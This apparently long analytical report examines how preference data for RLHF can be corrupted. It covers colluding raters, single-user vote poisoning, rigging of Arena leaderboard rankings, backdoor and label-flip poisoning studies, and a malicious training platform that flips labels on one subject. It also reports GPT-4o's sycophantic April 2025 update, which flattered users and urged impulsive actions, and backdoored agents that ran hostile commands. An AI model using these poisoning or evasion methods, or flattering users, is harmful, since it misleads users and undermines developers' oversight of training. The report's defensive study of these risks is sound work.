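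Suppose ten raters judge every pair. Six are honest, work independently and are right 75% of the time. The other four copy their choices from a shared list unrelated to quality. A majority vote, with ties settled by a coin toss, is still right 68% of the time. Dawid-Skene is right only half the time. Because the four always agree with one another, the model fits the data best by treating them as nearly perfect and the honest six as guessing, so its estimated answers follow the list. Four accounts run by one person could have this effect, and so could four contractors who consult the same chatbot, although a good chatbot would give better answers than the list.

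The method also needs a crowd that is mostly right. If every rater's accuracy changed from 90% to 10% and every true answer were reversed, the votes would look the same, so the developer has to assume which situation is real. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) proves that its estimator can recover every label under the Dawid-Skene model despite adversarial workers, if the crowd's collective accuracy is high enough. A few hidden questions with known answers can show whether the crowd is mostly right, which is a good reason to combine the two checks.

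### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Peer prediction is meant to reward raters for honest reports when nobody knows the right answers. Miller and colleagues proposed the first version in 2005, and *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains how it works. The company treats a rater's report as a forecast of what another rater will report, and scores the forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the other rater's actual report. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to AI models and states the idea behind it, that "honest and informative answers are better predictors of others' answers".

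Suppose two raters are each right 90% of the time, on pairs where either answer is equally likely to be better. If one honestly reports A, an honest second rater will also report A with probability 0.82. The first rater's score is ln 0.82 = −0.20 if they agree and ln 0.18 = −1.71 if they don't. An honest rater averages −0.47, and one who reverses every answer averages −1.44, so lying lowers a rater's pay as long as the other rater is honest. The company must know the 0.82 in advance, which is hard for a new kind of prompt.

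The flaw is that raters can coordinate on uninformative ratings. If everyone always clicks the left-hand answer, they always agree and each score −0.20, which is higher than they would score by rating honestly.

Later versions subtract the agreement that chance would produce. One takes the rate at which two raters agree on the same pair and subtracts the rate at which their choices match on different pairs. Honest raters score 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. Raters who always click left score 1 − 1 = 0, so that strategy no longer works. But suppose all the raters pick the longer answer, which appears on the left half the time and is no better on average than the shorter one. Their choices match on every shared pair and on half of the different ones, so they score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, which is again more than honest raters score. A lone honest rater in this group would score about zero, because the others'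 choices are unrelated to quality.

Raters could arrive at such a rule without conspiring, if each noticed that quick judgments based on length earn better bonuses. An auditor can test for this by checking how well length, position or formatting alone predicts the votes, and by including known-answer questions on which the shorter answer is clearly better.

Whether honesty is a rater's best choice also depends on how scores are converted into pay. Most peer prediction schemes guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average score, provided others are honest too. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that this is enough if pay rises linearly with the score, but companies often prefer other rules, such as a bonus above a threshold. A rater just short of the threshold may then do better with a gamble that lowers their average score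 but occasionally produces a high one. They looked for schemes in which honesty gives at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching any given score, so that it remains the best choice under any rule that pays more for higher scores. None of the existing schemes achieved this without strong assumptions. Their new scheme does in theory when raters choose between two options, as in most preference data, but it still relies on the other raters being honest.

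The economics literature already treats these payments as part of RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated raters among the reasons to design the payment before training a reward model. A bonus is most likely to work on inattentive raters, because they are weighing effort against money. The contractor who picked the worst answers on purpose was already risking dismissal, and a rater who misreports to steer the model may gladly give up a bonus to do it.

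## Accepting feedback from users

Chatbot users can also supply preference data, by clicking thumbs up or down or by choosing between two answers shown side by side. They know why they asked the question, so they can often judge the answer better than a paid rater can. But the main checks on paid raters don't work on users. Cai and Li point out in *Users as Annotators* (2025) that users choose their own questions, so the company can't insert a test question or show someone the same pair twice. The company also doesn't pay users, so it has no bonus to withhold.

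Companies still train on these votes, as OpenAI did for a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that turned out sycophantic. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why developers have considered this low-risk. The votes of many other users dilute those of any one person. Earlier research suggested that preference training changes a model's tone, style and readiness to refuse, but not its knowledge. And users can only rate what the model writes, so they can't put their own text into the training data.

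### A single user's votes

Hillel and colleagues tested these reasons at MIT on two open models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. Their main results are for one of them, Zephyr-7B-beta. A typical run used 1,800 training examples from a public dataset of ordinary feedback and 200 that imitated one malicious user's votes. Most runs used KTO, the method that learns from single votes.

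The attacker in this experiment can only write prompts and vote. To promote a false claim, the attacker writes a prompt that leads the model to give the false answer about half the time and an ordinary one otherwise, then rewards only the false one. The prompt has to produce both because the attacker can't reward a false answer the model never gives, and training would have little to reinforce if the model always gave it. GPT-5 gave the false answer to such prompts 43% of the time, and the two small models did so 47% and 68% of the time. Users can therefore largely determine the model's answers through their prompts, even though they can't write the answers themselves.

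After training, the researchers asked about the same subjects without the special prompt.

| What the attacker promoted | Training method | Choice of it in multiple-choice tests | Appearance in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about an invented animal | KTO | 5% before, 51% or 65% after | None with up to 2,000 malicious examples |
| Fake financial news | KTO | 34% before, 81% after | None with up to 2,000 malicious examples |
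| Insecure code | KTO | 53% after | 60% |
| Claim about an invented animal | DPO | 11% after | 5% |

The multiple-choice questions offered two answers, so a model choosing at random would pick the false one half the time. At 51%, the model no longer favoured the truth about the invented animal, but it didn't favour the falsehood either. The figure rose to 65% when the attacker also included the ordinary question in the prompt. The attack worked better with fake news, such as a sudden fall in a share index, although the model already chose the fake news a third of the time before the attack.

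Diluting the malicious examples with clean data gave little protection. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of malicious examples and much less on their share of the data. They attribute this to the malicious examples all pushing the model in one direction, while the clean ones are mostly about other topics and so do not contradict them.

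That explanation also suggests that dilution might work if thousands of honest users asked about the same share index, because their votes would oppose the attacker's. The clean examples came from a general dataset, so few of them can have had this effect. The experiment also stopped at 10,000 clean examples, and nobody knows whether a hundred votes would still matter among ten million.

The results are mixed on whether preference training changes only style. When the researchers put the false claims about the invented animal directly into the training data, as someone with inside access could, the model chose them in 97% of multiple-choice tests and repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers, so preference training can change what a model asserts. But when the attacker could only submit prompts and vote, the invented facts and fake news did not appear in open-ended answers even when 2,000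 of 5,000 examples were malicious. They appeared in 16% of answers in a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, though few attackers could supply half of all feedback.

Insecure code was the exception. The attacker rewarded programs that fetched data from a website without checking that the site was genuine, and after training, the model wrote such programs in 60% of open-ended tests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model between two behaviors it already has than to give it a new belief that contradicts its existing knowledge. If they are right, an auditor should worry less about users who invent facts and more about users who encourage bad behavior the model already has.

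The effect under DPO was much smaller, at 11% compared with 51% or 65% under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two "comparable". Their wording also leaves it unclear whether 11% is the new rate or the increase over the original model. One weak result isn't enough to support their conclusion that the weakness doesn't depend on the training method. The KTO results are still more relevant to thumbs-up votes, which don't come in pairs.

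The researchers assembled the malicious votes themselves rather than collecting them through a live product. They also didn't test any commercial training system, and companies may filter votes in ways outsiders can't see. But ordinary testing would probably not reveal such an attack. Scores on a short general-knowledge exam hardly changed, so a developer would have to ask the model about the right subject to notice it.

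### Votes on ranking sites

Public sites that rank AI models have the same weakness, and researchers can study it using real voting records. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes for one, and then learns their names. The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the AI models by the resulting scores. Arena now reports more than 10 million users a month and over 82 million votes.

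A high rank on Arena is good publicity, so a model's developer has a motive to cheat. Users' votes can also become training data. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models there, to help improve those models. In October 2026, Arena described training an image generator on 5 million votes.

The site hides the models' names so that visitors can't vote for a favourite. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that, with well-chosen prompts, a simple program that counted the words in an answer could tell whether a particular model had written it, with more than 95% accuracy for most models. They also simulated an attacker who votes only when the target model appears. Six of the eight one-place moves they simulated among the top five models took fewer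 than 1,000 votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts because any one model appears in few comparisons.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can also use comparisons that don't include the target model. A Bradley-Terry score depends on the strength of a model's opponents. If the target has often beaten model B, a vote for B against any third model makes those wins count for more. In their simulations, 20,000 false votes spread over all comparisons raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on the target. They report that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a rank. Because they count every comparison as a vote, the comparable figure from the simulations by Huang and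 colleagues is the number of prompts, which was 9,000 or more even for a one-place move.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a public set of about 100,000 votes and found that many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 added votes. Some gained as many as 20 places with 10,000. The number of added votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number already in the ranking. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so a move that takes 2,000 votes in the smaller set would take about 100,000 there.

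Fleisig and colleagues also raised models' ranks without any false votes, by adding only comparisons on which the target model tended to do well, such as prompts in one language. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place with prompts in Hungarian. Each vote can be sincere, so checking whether users vote honestly would not detect this kind of manipulation.

Careless users can also move the rankings. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) replaced 10% of 55,000 votes with random ones. Two of the three models they followed moved five places, one up and one down. When an attacker cast the same share of votes, all three models rose at least four places.

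When these studies appeared, Chatbot Arena already used bot detection, limited the number of votes per day from each internet address, and looked for unusual voting patterns. It also removed the most frequently repeated prompts and discarded votes on answers that named the model. Huang and colleagues told the site about their attack in August 2024 and worked with it on further protection, including user login. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, included plans for an optional login and more statistical checks. Under its current policy, Arena lists a model only after the model has received at least 1,000 votes.

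These defences were not hard to get past in October 2024. Zhao and colleagues used a program to send 100 prompts to the live site and submit votes. They voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the ranking. The following January, the site's operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings. Their statement is weak evidence that nobody had tried, since a program had recently passed the site's bot detection.

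### What the defences cost honest users

The simplest defence is a limit on how much each account can contribute. Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

total cost = (N/m, rounded up) × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of identifying the model

where N is the number of actions the attacker needs and m is the number each account may take. Without any defences, they put the total at about $440, nearly all of it for building the program that identifies the model. With a limit of 50 prompts per account, the attacker who needs 206,000 prompts must obtain 4,120 accounts.

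Limits do less to protect a model trained on user votes, because an attacker may need far fewer votes. If a developer counts at most ten votes per account, the attacker needs only ten accounts to get a hundred counted.

A limit also restricts honest users who reach it. Huang and colleagues suggest setting it at, for example, the median number of prompts that ordinary users submit, which would restrict about half of those users. A chatbot company can instead let everyone chat and vote freely but use only a limited number of votes from each person in training. People who use the product all day for specialised work would then lose most of their influence, although their judgments may be the hardest to replace.

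Fleisig and colleagues also recommend that ranking sites stop visitors from viewing many comparisons without voting, since an attacker skips the ones that don't help the attack. But an honest visitor may skip a comparison because the answers seem equally good. Unless the site counts a tie as a vote, the rule would push that visitor to guess.

### Proof of distinct identity

A limit per account is only useful if one person can't easily open hundreds of accounts. Sites can require each account to have a confirmed email address, social media profile or phone number. Most honest users already have one of these, so the requirement itself adds little work for them, while an attacker has to acquire many. People without a suitable phone number or profile can't take part, which makes the votes less representative.

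The larger drawback is the loss of privacy. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. Someone who has given a phone number may hesitate to ask about an illness or a debt, and the developer then gets less feedback on such questions. LMArena promised users that their prompts and votes were anonymous and not connected to identifying information. A site could try to keep that promise by having a separate service confirm that each user is a distinct person without revealing who they are, but users would then have to trust that service.

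Identity checks also can't stop people from renting out verified accounts, as some raters do on Outlier. Huang and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough money could hire many real people.

### Excluding prompts that dictate the answer

The attack in the MIT experiment depends on prompts that contain the answer the attacker wants. A developer could therefore compare each answer with its prompt and discard the vote if the answer mostly repeats the prompt's wording. Hillel and colleagues call for better ways of cleaning feedback data but did not test this method.

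Many honest requests would fail the same test. People paste in a letter and ask for corrections, offer two slogans and ask which is better, or ask for a quotation in a different format. A good answer to each repeats much of the prompt. If the developer drops all these votes, the model gets less feedback on editing, one of its uses. A narrower rule could exclude only prompts that tell the model to choose an answer at random, but an attacker could reword the instruction.

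The filter also misses an attacker who waits for the model to make a mistake unprompted. Before any training, the small model chose the fake financial news in a third of tests. An attacker can encourage an error that common by asking an ordinary question several times and voting for the wrong answers.

Ranking sites can reject repeated prompts or give them less weight. This makes an attack more expensive because the attacker has to prepare a new way of identifying the model for each prompt, which Huang and colleagues estimate costs about $2.20. But when a thousand people sincerely ask the same common question, most of their votes also count little or not at all.

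### Weighting users by estimated reliability

Cai and Li propose estimating how carefully each user votes and training only on the votes of the more careful ones. The product shows each user pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model, without saying which is which. A user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, picks the stronger model's answer with probability

P(picks stronger) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

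where μ is the rate at which fully attentive people prefer the stronger model. If μ is 0.74, an attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user with η = 0.2 does so about 27 times. Chance typically moves each total by about three, so 50 votes are enough to separate most users of the two kinds. An algorithm similar to the one used for the Dawid-Skene model then estimates each user's attentiveness.

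They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each. Attentive users' votes came from a reward model, and careless users' votes came from coin tosses. In the main tests, they kept the 80% of users with the highest estimates and trained a model on their votes with DPO. Its win rate against the original model was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on everyone's votes. The users and their mistakes were simulated, so the gain could be smaller in practice.

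The method has a downside for every user, because one of the two answers comes from a weaker model. A large gap between the models makes careless users easier to spot but gives honest users a worse second answer. When both answers came from the same model, the filter had no quality gap to detect and produced no gain.

Users with unusual needs are likely to suffer most. In their main analysis, Cai and Li assume that μ is the same for everyone. If the stronger model wins 74% of comparisons overall but only 55% on poetry, a perfectly attentive user who asks only about poetry gets an estimated attentiveness of 0.21, and the developer discards that user's votes as careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account, but this requires enough votes in each group.

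Filters on ranking sites can penalise unusual tastes even more heavily. Min and colleagues tried discarding any vote against a model that past votes strongly favoured over its opponent. If one model is expected to beat another in 75% of comparisons and the threshold is 70%, the site discards every vote for the weaker model, including those from the quarter of honest users who preferred it. With the threshold at 70%, the best attacks still raised a model by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under a looser threshold.

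A hostile user can also get a high reliability estimate. Suppose someone votes honestly on 45 comparisons and promotes a false claim, which both models make equally often, on the other five. With μ at 0.74, this person picks the stronger model about 72% of the time and gets an estimated attentiveness of 0.9. Min and colleagues found the same weakness in a test for unusual voters. When the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally, the test caught only 20% of the cheating, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.

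Huang and colleagues found one way to catch attackers who use the public ranking to copy ordinary voting patterns. The site publishes a slightly falsified ranking and looks for users whose votes follow it. Larger changes to the ranking catch more attackers but make it less accurate for everyone else.

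## Estimating how much poisoned preference data a model tolerates

A chatbot user can only vote on answers the model has written, but someone who can edit the training records can also reverse other people's votes or write both answers. A developer may have trouble telling whether anyone has done so. *PoisonBench* (2024), a set of standard tests for such attacks, points out that the owner of a model usually lacks the full history of its preference data, whether people or commercial AI models produced it.

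*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) distinguishes two attacks on a stored dataset. A label-flip attack reverses the recorded choice on existing pairs, so the dataset stays the same size. An injection attack adds new pairs. If training only counted votes, one flip would change the margin as much as two injections, because it removes an honest vote and adds a false one. When 90 of 100 votes favour the better answer, an attacker would need 40 flips or 80 injections to produce a tie. The advantage of injection is that the attacker can choose the prompts and write the answers.

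Someone who controls the training platform, the software that turns preference data into a trained model, can alter records after the developer has checked them. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers usually assume an outside attacker poisons at most 5% of the data, because a larger share might alert the developer. That limit doesn't apply when the developer is the attacker. Someone who controls a compromised platform can also access every record, but has to keep the developer from noticing.

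Some attackers want general damage, such as worse answers on every subject or on one. Others want a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only on a cue. The cue can be a fixed string of characters or a kind of message. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) poisoned DPO training so that an angry tone in a violent request would act as the cue. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025), the cue was a dialect. The researchers took a set of example answers that a model learns to imitate and added prompts in African American Vernacular English paired with toxic replies. With 1% of the data poisoned, a small model became markedly more toxic towards prompts in that dialect, while its replies to standard American English changed comparatively little. People who write in the dialect would trigger the behaviour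 without knowing it.

### Poisoned comparisons

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious rater who wanted a model to comply with harmful requests whenever a secret cue appeared. They altered part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. Without poison, the reward model scored the safer of two answers higher in about 75% of test pairs. When the cue was present, that figure fell to 44% with 212 poisoned comparisons (0.5% of the data) and to about 30% with 4% poisoned. On prompts without the cue, the reward model stayed as accurate as before even with 10% poisoned, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the attack.

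Corrupting the policy took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) before the behaviour persisted through RLHF. The attacker can't choose or label the answers that the policy writes during reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr found that less poisoned data was enough when the models trained for longer or the attacker targeted a single harmful topic.

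Their attack also relied on the same person writing the prompt and judging the answers, as was the case when Anthropic collected the data. The researchers suggest giving these jobs to different people. A malicious participant could then plant a cue or reward it, but would need an accomplice to do both.

Another early study, *RLHFPoison* (2023), introduced RankPoison, an attack that flips selected labels. According to Abbas and colleagues, the trained model wrote noticeably longer answers when a prompt began with the cue, and its behaviour on other prompts changed little. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) instead added new pairs, each setting a poisoned answer against one that raters had rejected. The reward model then scored poisoned answers above the ones raters had preferred, although its training data contained no such comparisons.

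*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to make DPO models give harmful answers on a cue, compared with 3–4% in earlier work on RLHF. The 0.5% figure applies to an attacker who had full access to the model and used it to pick the most damaging examples. Random selection required far more examples, so the comparison doesn't show that DPO is six to eight times as fragile as RLHF.

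*PoisonBench* compared many models and found a log-linear relation between the poisoned share of the data and the effect. If the effect rises with the logarithm of the share, each doubling adds the same amount, so going from 0.5% to 1% does as much harm as going from 5% to 10%. The reward models of Rando and Tramèr roughly fit this pattern. Their accuracy on the cue fell by about 14 points as the share rose from 0.5% to 4%, which is three doublings at nearly 5 points each. If the pattern holds, halving the poison in a badly contaminated dataset would bring only a modest improvement.

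The most recent DPO result is much weaker than the one from 2024. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to make models volunteer a negative opinion whenever a certain subject came up. The share of tests in which they did so rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Both models had nevertheless learned the poisoned preferences almost completely. After training, Pythia gave the attacker's favoured answer a higher probability than its rival in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, and Qwen did so in 99.6%. A likely reason their output didn't reflect these preferences, suggested by Wu and colleagues, is that DPO adjusts the probability of one answer relative to another. If a model gave the poisoned answer a probability of 0.1% and its rival 0.01%, the poisoned answer would be ten times as likely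 as its rival, but the model would still write something else nearly every time.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, raises the probability of the poisoned answer directly. In the same study's main experiments, which used other tasks and models, supervised fine-tuning with 2–10% of the data poisoned produced the attacker's behaviour in 82–100% of tests. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so chance may account for part of the difference between 30% and 7%. The attackers in the two DPO studies also had different goals, since one sought compliance with harmful requests and the other sought an unprompted opinion.

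A developer might have welcomed the poisoned data. Training on it raised Qwen's score on a helpfulness test by 18 points.

### Poison at other stages

A model may already have a backdoor by the time preference training begins. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to make them produce gibberish on a cue. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

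The researchers found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a given number of poisoned examples had about the same effect among 1,000 clean examples as among 100,000. They did not test preference data or check whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages of training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test whether a backdoor survives clean training. They poisoned the pretraining data of three small models, then used clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn each into an agent that carries out commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a hostile program on the user's machine. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned and a cue that can occur in ordinary requests, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the hostile command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of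 prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. DPO on honest preferences did almost nothing to remove the backdoor, which worked on 92.0% of prompts before that stage and 91.3% after it.

A rarer cue worked less well, and its success depended heavily on the amount of poison. In single runs of the largest model, cutting the poison from 0.1% of the data to 0.0005% reduced success from 20.0% to 1.4%. The smaller amount was still 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish. A complicated action that has to survive further training evidently takes more poison than a simple one measured right after pretraining.

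Using rewards that a computer can check avoids the risk of poisoned preference labels, but somebody still has to supply the prompts, and those can be poisoned too. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO, an algorithm often used with such rewards, "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", because it uses no outside preference labels. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned prompts to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science or programming, and left the checking program unchanged. Across five models, the rate of harmful answers when the cue was present rose from 9–25% to 60–76%. Training on the 200 prompts alone gave 59–77%, so the thousands of clean problems had hardly diluted their effect.

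### Whether count or share matters

The table below compares the main results. When a study reports only the share or only the number of poisoned examples, readers can calculate the other if they know the size of the dataset.

| Study | Training that used the poison | Poisoned examples | Share of data | Effect on the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model | 212 | 0.5% | Accuracy fell from 75% to 44% |
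| Rando and Tramèr | Full RLHF | About 2,100 | About 5% | Harmful behaviour survived |
| *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* | DPO, chosen examples | – | 0.5% | Harmful answers |
| Wu and colleagues | DPO | – | 10% | 30% and 7% success |
| Wu and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | 266 to 1,000 | 2–10% | 82–100% success |
| Guo and colleagues | Checkable rewards | 200 | About 2% | 60–76% success |
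| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 250 | 0.00016–0.0035% | Gibberish |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, then clean stages | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% success |

Most work on poisoned preference data can't show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset, because the two rise together when the dataset's size is fixed. Souly and colleagues noted in 2025 that earlier attacks on post-training had not varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

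Experiments that separate the number of poisoned examples from their share of the data suggest that the number matters more. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, in which the attacker wanted the model to make hidden calls to outside software. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data. Attacks commonly succeeded from about 1,000 poisoned examples. But the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, which is a narrow range for testing dilution. In the *LLM Hypnosis* experiment on user feedback, the number of malicious votes also mattered more than their share.

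According to Yang and colleagues, however, Nika and colleagues proved in 2025 that the number of poisoned pairs an attacker must insert to mislead RLHF on a stored dataset grows in proportion to the dataset's size.

Yang and colleagues studied flips instead. They worked with DPO on a simplified policy whose probabilities depend on a fixed list of features of each answer. Training follows the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the push that the data exert on the policy. They proved that flipping one label changes the gradient by a fixed amount, whatever state the policy is in. The attacker's task is then to find flips whose changes add up to cancel the honest data's resistance to the policy the attacker wants. To reach that policy exactly,

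number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

where ‖g‖ is the strength of the honest data's push away from the attacker's policy, and β is the constant in DPO papers that keeps the policy close to its starting point. With β = 0.1 and a push of 100, the attacker needs at least 500 flips. This is a minimum, and for some targets no set of flips will work. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) sums up the two lines of theory: insertion may take a large poisoned set, while well-chosen flips can succeed with a small one.

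The formula also suggests how to reconcile theory and experiment. The push is a sum over all the comparisons in the dataset, so copying every comparison ten times makes it about ten times as strong, and the attacker needs about ten times as many flips. But adding comparisons about unrelated subjects may not strengthen it, if the attacker doesn't mind the model behaving normally on those subjects.

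Most of the clean data in the backdoor experiments was unrelated to the poison. A secret cue never occurs in honest records, so nothing in them contradicts what the poison teaches about it. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean fine-tuning data a hundredfold, they added harmless instructions and kept the number of refused harmful requests equal to the number of poisoned ones. Their result shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute poison, but it doesn't show what a hundredfold increase in relevant data would do.

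If this reading is right, the number of poisoned comparisons matters when an attack relies on a cue that never appears in honest data. For an attack that damages the model's behavior on a subject honest raters also judge, the poisoned share of comparisons on that subject matters instead.

Attacks that poison the same number of examples can differ widely in how often they succeed. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) held the model, the clean data, the cue and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and changed only which examples were poisoned. The success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. A developer who tests a model's tolerance by poisoning randomly chosen examples will therefore tend to overestimate it, since a real attacker may choose them carefully.

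An auditor can at least compare these counts with what one participant could supply. If the roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors shared 33,000 prompts evenly, each ranked answers to about 800 prompts. That is nearly four times the 212 comparisons that corrupted a reward model in Rando and Tramèr's experiment.

### The same flips in one subject

Suppose a dataset holds 100,000 comparisons, and raters prefer the better answer 90% of the time. An attacker can flip 600 labels, or 0.6% of the total. If the attacker flips a share f of the labels at random, the recorded preference for the better answer falls from p to

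p − f × (2p − 1)

If the attacker spreads 600 flipped labels evenly over the 100,000 comparisons, the recorded preference for the right answer falls from 90% to 0.9 − 0.006 × 0.8, or about 89.5%. If the attacker instead puts all 600 into one subject that makes up 1% of the data, such as the side effects of one group of medicines, they flip 60% of that subject's 1,000 labels. The recorded preference there falls to 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 42%, and the model learns the wrong answer.

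| | Flips spread evenly | Flips in one subject |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the better answer, whole dataset | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Votes for the better answer, that subject | 89.5% | 42% |
| Fitted lead of the better answer, that subject | 2.15 | −0.32 |
| Trained policy's probability of the better answer, that subject | Over 99.9% | 17% |

The last row assumes that both answers start out equally likely and that the optimisation strength is 5, as in the earlier table of rater panels. An attacker who flipped only votes for the better answer would need fewer flips, since 400 would produce a tie and any more would reverse the result.

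Because the first row is the same in both columns, no check on the dataset as a whole can tell the two attacks apart. In a random sample of 500 comparisons, an auditor would expect about 50 votes for the worse answer from honest raters and two or three more from the attack. Fifty comparisons from the affected subject would reveal the attack, because the better answer would win about 21 of them instead of 45. But the auditor has to know which subject to sample, and this dataset could hold a hundred subjects of that size.

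The example treats each subject separately, but a real model doesn't. What the model knows about other medicines may keep its answers closer to the truth, or the false pattern may spread to its answers about those medicines.

Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, built a concentrated attack of this kind into a simulated training platform. Many developers rely on free software for RLHF, and one popular library had more than 8 million downloads when they wrote. Their platform used a classifier to find comparisons on the attacker's subject, flipped some or all of those labels, and otherwise trained normally. In the test case, the customer wanted a model to produce less hate speech, and the platform flipped labels on comparisons involving hate speech.

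They trained two small reward models this way. Flipping a quarter of the relevant labels lowered overall accuracy from 65.7% to 63.7% in one model and from 66.7% to 65.6% in the other. Flipping all of them lowered it to 59.1% and 63.4%, respectively. A customer with no clean run for comparison could easily attribute these accuracies to the normal difficulty of predicting human taste.

Checks on raters don't help here, because the raters were honest and the customer's own copy of the data is still correct. An auditor can train a second reward model on that copy, using software from an independent source, and compare the two models' scores subject by subject.

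## Finding where honest raters reward agreement

Training can also go wrong when raters vote sincerely and the records are intact. Many people like answers that agree with them, so their honest votes can teach a model to agree when it should correct them. Checks for careless, lying or hostile participants won't reveal this problem, because nobody has misreported anything.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

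On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the votes probably added to the shift toward sycophancy.

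OpenAI did not publish how it weighted its signals, but a made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.5 higher than flattery, and user votes score flattery 1 higher than the correction. If the votes make up 20% of the total reward, the correction still leads by 0.2. At 40%, flattery leads by 0.1, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it. OpenAI launched the update because of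 the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same votes as the new reward. If users' votes favour flattery, a more flattering model will look like an improvement in both the test and the reward. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, and the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. This is a sharper disagreement than OpenAI describes.

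By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. But the votes can't explain everything, because The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

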